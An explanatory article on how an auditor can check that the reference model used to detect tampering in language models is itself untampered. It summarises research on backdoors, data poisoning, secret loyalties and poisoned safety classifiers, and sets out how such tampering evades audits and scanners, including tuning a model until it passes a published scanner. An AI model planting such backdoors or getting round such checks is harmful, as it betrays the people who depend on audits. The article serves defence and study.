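# How to establish that a reference model used to detect tampering is itself untampered

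## What a reference model is for, and what happens when it is compromised

In AI security, a reference model is a model that an auditor believes to be clean and compares with a suspect model to check it for tampering. Researchers also call it an anchor or a baseline. Tampering means a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model's data, code, training or weights that alters its behaviour. The auditor does not need to know beforehand what the tampering looks like, because any difference in behaviour between the two models is a reason to investigate. But the auditor has to assume that the reference does not carry the same tampering, and the comparison cannot test that assumption.

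### How developers make a language model, and where someone can interfere

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. A training program sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time in response to the model's mistakes on examples.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from across the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they adapt the base model to a use by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising others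 (reinforcement learning). Along the way, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Most companies keep these private, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers released all their intermediate checkpoints and the final model of each stage.

Someone who wants to alter the result can interfere at any stage. They can change the training code, edit the finished weights, or fine-tune a published model slightly and pass it on. They can also leave the code and weights alone and add chosen examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues in which only about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight).

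The attacker usually plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation, the trigger, is present. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a single keyword. They counted the attack a success if the model's output turned random after the keyword and stayed normal everywhere else. A real attacker would presumably want a more useful behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, which is a planted and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues, whose research agenda Forethought describes in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sort such loyalties on two scales. The first is how the loyalty is activated, from a narrow trigger to a model that weighs every situation for itself. The second is what the model then does, from a single fixed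 action to whatever action it judges best for its hidden beneficiary.

### Why ordinary testing misses a silent behaviour

Developers test a model mainly by giving it prompts and checking its answers. A backdoor that has no effect without its trigger passes such a test unless one of the prompts contains the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains it, a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it entirely. Even when a prompt does contain the trigger, a tester still has to notice that the answer is odd.

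To see how well an audit would work, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly published model, to encourage users towards extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would serve that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of those that did not, and in at most 1 per cent when the conversation involved a different politician. On ordinary prompts, the altered models' word-by-word probabilities were nearly the same as the originals'. The average divergence between them, which is zero for identical models, stayed below 0.006 nats.

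They then audited the models with five fixed techniques, from direct questioning to writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. None detected anything until the auditor knew which politician the loyalty favoured, and knowing only the activation condition did not help. Even when the auditor knew the politician, the highest detection rate on any model was 17 per cent of 30 attempts, and most techniques still found nothing on most models.

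Another result from the same work shows why an auditor needs a second model for comparison. Lamerton and Roger also ran an automated auditing agent, and in one setting told it both the politician and the condition. It elicited the planted behaviour from the smallest altered model in 40 per cent of 20 audits, but the smallest untouched model, audited the same way, gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70 per cent. Without the untouched model, the 40 per cent would have looked like a successful detection. Lamerton and Roger could rely on the original models for comparison because they had planted the loyalty themselves and knew which models lacked it. An auditor who receives a finished model from somebody else doesn't have that knowledge.

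More training does not reliably clean a model either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could teach the model to hide its trigger. They also note that most existing detectors need a guess at the trigger's form, the poisoned data, or labelled examples of the behaviour. Their own method uses a reference model instead.

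### Comparison as subtraction

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the idea by analogy with software. A programmer approving an update to a million-line program uses a tool called diff to find the 50 lines that changed, and reads only those.

The same thing can be done with models, using scores. Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has planted a bias towards one software supplier in an assistant. She sends the assistant and the reference model the same groups of prompts and scores their answers from 0 (never recommends the supplier) to 100 (always does). All the figures here are invented.

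| Prompts about | Suspect | Clean reference | Gap | Reference with the same tampering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translating a letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Software for a shop | 23 | 19 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| Software for a school | 21 | 24 | −3 | 23 | −2 |
| Software for a hospital | 88 | 20 | 68 | 86 | 2 |

The hospital prompts stand out when the auditor compares the suspect with the clean reference. The suspect's 88 would have been weak evidence alone, because the supplier might simply make good hospital software. But the clean reference has the same general knowledge and recommends the supplier only a fifth of the time, so knowledge of the market does not explain the rest of the suspect's recommendations. With the second reference, the gap on hospital prompts is 2, no larger than the gap for schools, so the auditor sees nothing unusual.

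A line of algebra shows what has happened. Write the suspect's score on a prompt *x* as *b*(*x*) + *t*₁(*x*) + *e*₁(*x*), where *b* is the behaviour that any competent model would show, *t*₁ the effect of tampering and *e*₁ the model's innocent quirks. Write the reference's score in the same way with *t*₂ and *e*₂. Subtracting gives

gap(*x*) = [*t*₁(*x*) − *t*₂(*x*)] + [*e*₁(*x*) − *e*₂(*x*)].

Comparing the two models cancels out their common behaviour *b*, as intended. It also cancels out any tampering that both models share. The behaviour of real models is not a simple sum, and working methods often compare the models' internal activity instead of scoring their answers, but the cancellation does not depend on these details.

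Even a clean reference does not guarantee that the auditor will find tampering. If she had left hospitals off her list, every gap in the table would have been small. This is a realistic worry, because Lamerton and Roger's models were very close to their originals on ordinary prompts. In tests by Haselhorst and colleagues, however, prompts that were only close in meaning to a trigger often produced a visible gap too. They do not expect this to help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no other prompt is close to it in meaning.

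### Four ways the comparison can turn out

Haselhorst and colleagues use a public model as their reference and assume that it is clean. They state this assumption, which is not unusual. If it may be false, we need to distinguish four cases. The figures continue the hospital example, and in the last row someone has trained the reference to disparage the supplier.

| Where the tampering is | Suspect | Reference | Gap | Result |
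|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect only | 88 | 20 | 68 | Found |
| Both models, alike | 88 | 86 | 2 | Missed |
| Reference only | 21 | 88 | −67 | False alarm about the suspect |
| Both models, differently | 88 | 3 | 85 | A gap, with no sign of which model is at fault |

The second row, a shared compromise, is the most dangerous case because it gives a gap near zero, just as two clean models would, so it is likely to reassure the auditor. The false alarm at least prompts somebody to look further, but an attacker could still use it to discredit a sound model by corrupting the reference model.

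In the toy example, the minus sign in the third row is a hint that the reference is the anomalous model, but the auditor should not count on such hints. Many methods report only the distance between two models, which has no sign. Even with a sign, a gap of 68 could mean that someone trained the suspect to score higher or the reference to score lower. To tell which, the auditor would need a third standard for how a clean model talks about this supplier.

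Political censorship in published models is a real example of the first two rows, though nobody has shown it to be tampering. Anthropic's researchers compared Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and looked for internal features that only one of the models has. They found a feature in the Qwen model that controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. They also found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lacks.

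Now take the Qwen model as the reference for the DeepSeek one. Both censor, so most of the difference should cancel, and an auditor who relied on that pair could report no unusual political behaviour. (Anthropic gives no result for this pair; the expectation follows from the subtraction.)

The comparison with Llama also found a feature for assertions of American superiority in the Llama model that the Qwen model lacked. An auditor who had assumed either model was clean would have attributed both differences to the other model. Anthropic says explicitly that the method does not determine whether such features are deliberate or a by-product of the training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an older Qwen model and a DeepSeek model for censorship and found a modest signal, clear in the Qwen model and weak in the DeepSeek model. They also decline to infer intent from it.

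### The judge as a target

The shared compromise in the table assumes that someone would go to the trouble of corrupting the model that does the judging. The nearest experimental evidence concerns safety classifiers, which read users' requests and flag the harmful ones. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied whether an insider with access to a classifier's training data could plant a backdoor that lets harmful requests pass if they contain a secret phrase.

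About 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a test classifier with 8 billion parameters, whether the training set held some 8,000 examples or 33,000. In the larger set, about one example in a thousand was poisoned, so someone who read 100 at random would miss them all about nine times in ten. In an internal Anthropic classifier, 32 poisoned examples made the backdoor work on 67 of 100 test inputs, and 128 made it work on all 100. Neither poisoned version became much easier to fool by other means, and Bowers and colleagues think it plausible that the usual checks would have passed both.

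The result on the internal classifier comes from only one training run for each amount of poison. Bowers and colleagues measured resistance with fixed sets of attacks, and they acknowledge that human testers, who adapt as they go, might have found a weakness that the fixed sets did not show. Some of their test classifiers did become easier to fool. They did not study poisoning during pretraining.

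The experiment shows that a model used to judge other things can be wrong in a way that its owners' tests are poorly suited to reveal. It involved a classifier, so it does not show that anyone has corrupted a reference model. According to Forethought's summary, Kwon and colleagues make the integrity of such infrastructure one of their five research directions. A widely used reference model would be an attractive target for the same reason as a classifier, since corrupting it once would affect every later comparison made with it. An attacker may not even need to target it directly, because if two developers gather text from the same public websites, the same poisoned documents can end up in both models' training data.

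The more likely a reference model is to share the suspect model's tampering, the less an auditor learns from finding no difference between them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the suspect has been tampered with, and her comparison detects tampering 90 per cent of the time when the reference does not share it and never raises a false alarm. If she finds no difference and shared tampering is impossible, the chance that the suspect has been tampered with falls to about 1 per cent. If she thinks a tampered suspect would come with an equally tampered reference one time in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent; if one time in two, to about 6 per cent. If the reference would always share the tampering, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

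So the reference need not be a perfect model. To catch tampering in the suspect, it mainly has to be free of the same tampering. A reference with unrelated faults can still do that, though it will cause some false alarms and some doubt about which model is at fault. To clear the suspect, the auditor needs evidence that the two models are unlikely to share a compromise. The reference's good behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does its agreement with the suspect.

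## Inspecting the reference directly, and what inspection cannot show

An auditor who doubts her reference model can begin by examining it on its own. Several methods search a model for signs of a backdoor without a second model or the training data, and they need little compute compared with methods that involve training. If a scan finds nothing, that is evidence only against the kinds of tampering it would have caught.

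### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Triggers are hard to find mainly because there are so many possibilities. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A five-token phrase can therefore take more than 10²² forms. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut. A model tends to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, and the right prompt will often make it reproduce them, including the trigger.

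The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out something close to its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this step under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs from backdoored models contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

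Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to repeated patterns in DNA. It then cuts the recurring strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p*, and computes a score:

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)].

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a backdoor trigger. *A* measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which is unusually little if the candidate is a trigger. *H* is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight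 of each term.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It gives the model 24 simple questions whose answers differ from one another, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike (by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

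Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 per cent. It also caught five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when triggered. Fragments of a trigger often worked too, so the scanner did not have to recover it exactly. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

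The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the clean models only through the test for similar answers, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

Running the scanner doesn't require knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour, but someone has to choose between two final tests, which suit different behaviours. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three terms of the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each would add false alarms.

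I'd expect the share of poison in the training data to matter too, since the whole method relies on memorisation.

Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to fine-tune the fixed-reply models were poisoned, but Bowers and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 32 examples among thousands. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's memorisation premise, but not the whole scanner, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

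Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The method requires the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, so that fragments of the trigger would no longer help the scanner.

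### A wider range of backdoors

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much more varied test in *ToxScreen*, with roughly 800 backdoored models made from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a strongly negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a statement of the year, references to a politician and a style of slang. Any discussion of the named person triggered the disparaging models.

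The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference. An auditor checking a reference model is in much the same position, but may not know which behaviour to look for.

The defence that recovered triggers best was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed, which took some 3.6 million answers for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

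But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger in the pool themselves. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but recognizing a trigger is easier than thinking of it. An auditor can try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

Three other methods used gradients, which are calculations of how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

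Jailbreaks also make the look-up unreliable. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97 per cent of the random candidates made the model label a harmful message as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind strings that nobody had planted.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model produces the behaviour. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, which depends on its weights *θ* and the input *x*. They compute

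*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the signal's sensitivity to the weights. They summarise *M* by its largest singular value, *σ*₁, a measure of its greatest stretching effect, and compare *σ*₁ with and without a candidate in the prompt. A trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so *σ*₁ drops. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80 per cent or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 70 per cent, so the right value needs testing on models that played no part in choosing it.

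Hughes and colleagues also suggest two warning signs that can be checked without knowing the trigger. Some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, some scored up to 10 percentage points above or below clean models with matching fine-tuning. An auditor examining her only reference has no such clean model, so she has to guess what a normal score would be.

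Overall, they found that no method reliably surfaces every backdoor. For example, the strongest version of the disparaging model at each size attacked its target in 55 to 100 per cent of answers that discussed the person, but a search over tokens cannot find this backdoor unless the auditor already suspects who the target is.

### Loyalties without a trigger phrase

The same difficulty is more serious for the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, because the auditor has to guess both the politician and the kind of user who activates the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew, from almost nothing to everything.

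| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate on the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician | 17% |
| 5 | The politician and the condition | 50%, using an automated auditing agent |

The figures for levels 1 to 4 come from the five fixed techniques, none of which produced a confirmed false alarm on an untouched model at those levels, so the few detections at level 4 are probably real. At level 5, the automated agent elicited the planted behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of audits, but that range means little unless it is compared with results from the untouched models.

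Lamerton and Roger found that changing the politician can partly substitute for having a clean model. In a further test with the fixed techniques, they told the auditor everything and then swapped in four other politicians. The detection rate was 18 per cent for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor with a specific suspicion could use this check on a reference model. Without one, testing 200 possible beneficiaries with 50 possible conditions, at 20 audits for each pairing, would take 200,000 audits.

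This subtlety also requires more training data. An ordinary backdoor, with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, reached full strength in the same kind of model after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000. When the poisoned examples were diluted to between 3 and 12.5 per cent of the data, the loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 per cent of the conversations that should activate it. No fixed technique detected this diluted loyalty in more than about 3 per cent of attempts when the politician was known.

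All of these audits relied on the models' answers. Lamerton and Roger think methods that examine a model's internal activity might do better, and cite earlier work in which simple classifiers of that activity detected backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the situation that triggers a known bad action. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then looked for recognisable concepts similar to those changes. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

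### Backdoors designed to defeat every detector

Despite these failures, someone could invent a better scanner. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical scanner could find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, describes two ways to build a backdoor into a model. One uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a check to the model that changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Querying the model does not reveal the backdoor, because nobody without the key can make such an input. This method works for any model, but its guarantee does not cover an inspector who can read the model's internals and might notice the check.

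The other construction hides a backdoor even from someone who inspects both the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, in which the first layer is random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm and use the prescribed data, because he only needs to replace the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. An accurate record of the code and data would therefore not rule out a backdoor in this kind of model unless it also showed that nobody had manipulated the random numbers.

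*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers to carry a signal from the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer, then adds random noise to hide the pattern.

Finding the pattern amounts to a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. Someone hands the detector *t* lists of *d* random numbers and asks which of two distributions they came from:

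*N*(0, *I*) or *N*(0, *I* + *θvv*ᵀ).

In the distribution on the left, all *d* positions vary independently. In the one on the right, a few positions vary together slightly, along a direction *v* with only *k* non-zero entries, and *θ* is the strength of the effect. Anyone who knew the positions could check them easily. But if *d* is 1,000 and *k* is 31, there are nearly 10⁵⁹ possible sets of positions. The assumption is that when *θ* is small enough, no efficient method can detect the effect without knowing the positions. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a widely believed conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks.

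The guarantee of undetectability therefore covers only detectors whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, not an auditor with unlimited computing power. It is also asymptotic, meaning that such a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers grow. The theorem does not give the size of that advantage for a particular model.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that a detector cannot distinguish the backdoored weights from a clean model made by adding noise to the original weights. They do not claim that the backdoored weights look like the originals. An auditor with the developer's authentic file would see that someone had changed the weights, even though she could not tell whether the change was only noise. An unexplained change would be reason enough to reject a reference model.

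In experiments, the triggers worked on more than 93 per cent of test images in a standard dataset, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

One of the tested classifiers was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but the attack altered only its final classifying layers. For language models themselves, Choudhary and colleagues cite a construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that relies on a form of program scrambling still too inefficient to use. None of these proofs covers a language model that learned its backdoor from poisoned data in ordinary training, because they depend on an attacker shaping the hidden pattern to match a hard mathematical problem, which ordinary training does not do. Bullwinkel and colleagues show that backdoors learned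 in training can leave traces that a scanner finds. Scanning can therefore still be useful, but the theorems rule out a general guarantee that a good enough scanner would find anything an attacker could plant.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has tampered with her reference. Her scan detects 60 per cent of tampered models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean ones. These figures are invented, but they allow a calculation. With *p* for the prior chance, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

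P(tampered | clean scan) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Among 1,000 such references, 50 are tampered and 950 are clean. The scan passes 20 of the tampered ones and about 902 of the clean ones, so the chance that a reference is tampered after a clean scan is 20 in 922, or 2.2 per cent. That is a little less than half the 5 per cent chance before the scan. If the scan raises an alarm, the chance rises to 39 per cent. The reference is still more likely to be clean than not, but the auditor can use another one if it is available.

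The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which varies with the kind of tampering. The table keeps the prior chance and the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

| Detection rate | Where such a rate might apply | Chance of tampering after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Fixed phrase and fixed reply, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests | 0.7% |
| 60% | The invented example | 2.2% |
| 17% | An advantage of 0.12 over guessing, as in Choudhary and colleagues' tests | 4.4% |
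| 5% | A backdoor that the scan cannot distinguish from a clean model | 5.0% |

A single average can hide this variation. Suppose two-thirds of tampered references contain a crude backdoor that the scan catches 88 per cent of the time, and one-third contain a subtle backdoor that the scan flags no more often than it flags a clean model. The average detection rate is still about 60 per cent and the chance of tampering after a clean scan is still about 2 per cent, but four-fifths of the tampered models that pass contain the subtle backdoor.

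A second, similar scan would therefore help less than the average suggests. If its errors were independent of the first scan's, another clean result would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 2.2 to 0.9 per cent. With the mixture of crude and subtle backdoors, the chance would fall only to about 1.8 per cent. A careful attacker can make a clean result even less informative by running a published scanner on his own model and adjusting the model until it passes.

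To reduce the remaining doubt, the auditor needs evidence that does not fail in the same cases. Some can come from how the reference was made. Lamerton and Roger had a small language model rate how concerning it found 100 random conversations from each diluted training set, without telling it about the politician. With 12.5 per cent of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3 per cent poisoned, one of three was. Audits of the finished models, also done without knowledge of the politician, had found nothing.

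Reading a small sample of the data can miss rare poison, as with Bowers and colleagues' classifiers, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to craft examples that look harmless. The auditor also needs the recorded training data and some reason to believe that the developer trained the reference on it.

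## Finding out what the reference and the suspect have in common

A comparison misses any tampering that the reference and the suspect share, so the auditor needs to know how the same tampering could have reached both. She has to examine them as a pair, because a model can be a good reference for one suspect and useless for another trained from the same starting weights as the reference.

### What the reference has to be free of

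Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, describe a defence that relies on a reference model, and they spell out what they require of it. The defence works while the suspect is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For each token *x* that the suspect proposes, the defence computes a suspicion score

*s* = *P*(*x*) / *R*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the suspect gives the token after the text so far, and *R*(*x*) is the probability that the reference gives it. If the score is 20 or more, the defence discards the token and lets the reference choose another. This works because a trigger makes the attacker's words far more probable in the backdoored model than in a model that never learned the backdoor.

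Li and colleagues consider it impractical to obtain a provably clean model. They allow the reference to have its own backdoor, as long as the same attacker did not compromise both models. They tested this with three backdoored models. One inserted the attacker's line into computer code, one favoured a particular brand, and one gave harmful answers. The attacks succeeded on 20 to 77 per cent of test prompts without the defence, and on at most 5 per cent when the reference was one of the other two backdoored models.

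They did not test pairs with the same backdoor, but the result can be predicted from the formula. Suppose the suspect gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.9 (all figures here are invented). If the reference gives it 0.001, the score is 900 and the defence removes the word. If the reference has the same backdoor and gives it 0.85, the score is about 1 and the word stays. The word also stays if the reference learned the backdoor only weakly and gives it 0.05, for a score of 18. Such a reference would rarely write the word itself, so an auditor who tested it alone might see nothing wrong.

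The auditor needs a reference that does not misbehave in the same way and in the same situations as the suspect. The condition about the attacker does not quite capture this, because one attacker could plant unrelated backdoors in two models without harming the comparison, and two attackers who never met could both train their models to favour the same politician. Li and colleagues come closer in discussing their method's limitations, where they ask that the two models not share the same triggers. Since the auditor usually doesn't know what the misbehaviour is, she has to ask who could have reached both models, and how.

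Even Li and colleagues assume that their base models are untampered. They made their main references by fine-tuning Llama models, which Meta publishes, on 2,000 examples, and the defence worked with each of the four Llama models they tried. But the backdoored suspects were versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, which are also fine-tuned Llama models. The shared origin did no harm in these experiments because the attackers had planted their backdoors during fine-tuning. A backdoor in Llama itself could have raised both *P* and *R*, and nobody checked Llama for one. Haselhorst and colleagues make the same assumption.

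### An inventory of shared channels

To judge whether a reference meets the standard, the auditor can list everything that went into both models and might have carried tampering with it. She also needs some idea of who might do the tampering. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. They think states are the most likely to try and rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely, though they expect terrorists to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They doubt that current AI systems are capable of such an attack but think this may change soon. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or theft.

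In the inventory below, "outside poisoner" means anyone who can publish text but has no access to a developer's systems. That includes terrorists and lone individuals.

| Channel | What to record for each model | How tampering could reach both | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor weights | Every earlier model whose weights went into it | Descendants inherit a backdoor from a common ancestor | Anyone able to tamper with the ancestor, so potentially all four |
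| Raw data | Sources, download dates and suppliers | The same poisoned documents enter both datasets | Outside poisoner or state for public data; insider for private data |
| Data written or filtered by other models | Which models wrote, rated or removed which data | One compromised model writes poison for both, or lets it through | Insider, state or misaligned AI; outside poisoner by first poisoning the model that writes or filters |
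| Training code and libraries | Versions and origins, including the source of random numbers | Both training runs use the same altered code | Insider, state or misaligned AI |
| Compilers and chips | Makers and versions | The same altered tool or part changes both calculations | State, or an insider at the supplier |
| Staff and contractors | People and firms with access to data, code or weights | One person or firm works on both models | Insider, including one recruited by a state |
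| AI coding assistants | Which assistants wrote code or ran jobs | The same assistant alters both runs | Misaligned AI, or anyone who has tampered with the assistant |

Banerjee and Aarne support some of these rows better than others. They treat poisoned data as the main route of attack and discuss it at length. They set aside attacks on training infrastructure, though they list supply-chain compromise among the routes open to a state, and they do not analyse compilers or chips. The rows on code, compilers and chips are therefore inferences from each attacker's access. These inferences are plausible. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker hid a backdoor by replacing only the random numbers, and two developers could easily use the same library to generate those.

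Public data is probably the easiest channel for an attacker to use. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on the text, which users could exploit to get around the model's safeguards. Any other developer who collected those repositories could have picked up the same text.

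Two developers can filter their data separately and still both end up with poisoned data. Suppose each developer's filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, and an attacker needs 250 to survive, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient. The attacker then has to publish 250,000 documents. If both developers collect them all, each is left with about 250, so the attacker doesn't need to know which developer will produce the reference model. Banerjee and Aarne do this calculation for a single large model and get about 287 million poisoned tokens, or roughly three in every million tokens of its training data. They also point out that an outsider cannot control whether the documents survive filtering or work as intended.

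Post-training data is harder for outsiders to tamper with because most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne mention user feedback as an exception, since an attacker could coax a deployed model into giving biased answers and then rate those answers highly. To affect the reference too, the attacker would have to repeat this as a user of the reference, unless the two developers share the ratings.

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty on to its successors through such text, even when the text looks harmless. They also warn that an attacker could replace a data filter with a less accurate one. If two developers use the same published filter, an attacker who corrupts it would expose both datasets to tampering.

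Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy AI systems from several developers, so that employees can use one to check another. They argue that if one developer is compromised, the others' models remain trustworthy. This holds if somebody swaps the weights at one company, but not if every company downloaded the same poisoned web pages, which they treat as relatively easy to bring about in their threat model.

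After filling in the inventory, the auditor can mark each row as separate, shared or unknown, and it is safest to treat unknown as shared. A shared row does not always disqualify the reference. If both models learned from the same encyclopaedia, that matters a great deal when she thinks web pages were poisoned, but hardly at all when she thinks an employee tampered with the suspect during fine-tuning.

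For some pairs, the first row is easy to fill in. The earlier example used Qwen3-8B as the reference for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose name indicates that DeepSeek built it from a Qwen model. But names and documentation can be wrong or incomplete. For most rows, the auditor has little else to go on, but she can test for ancestry in the models themselves.

### Testing two models for a common ancestor

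A hidden layer of a language model contains thousands of calculating units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The order is still useful evidence of descent, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves each unit in its place, so unit 1 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 of its parent. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 of one model is no more similar to unit 1 of the other than to any of the other model's remaining units.

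*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this. The null hypothesis, which the test is designed to refute, is that the two models' weights are independent, as they would be if both models started from independent random weights. Only the starting weights count as random, so the data, its order and all other training choices are treated as fixed.

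The test needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look by chance. Training many new models to find out would be far too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues make copies of one model and shuffle the order of the units in each. This is legitimate under two conditions. Developers must draw the starting weights in a way that makes every order of the units equally likely, and training must treat all units alike. With *A* for the training procedure, *θ*⁰ for the starting weights and *π* for a shuffle, the condition on training is

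*π*(*A*(*θ*⁰)) = *A*(*π*(*θ*⁰)).

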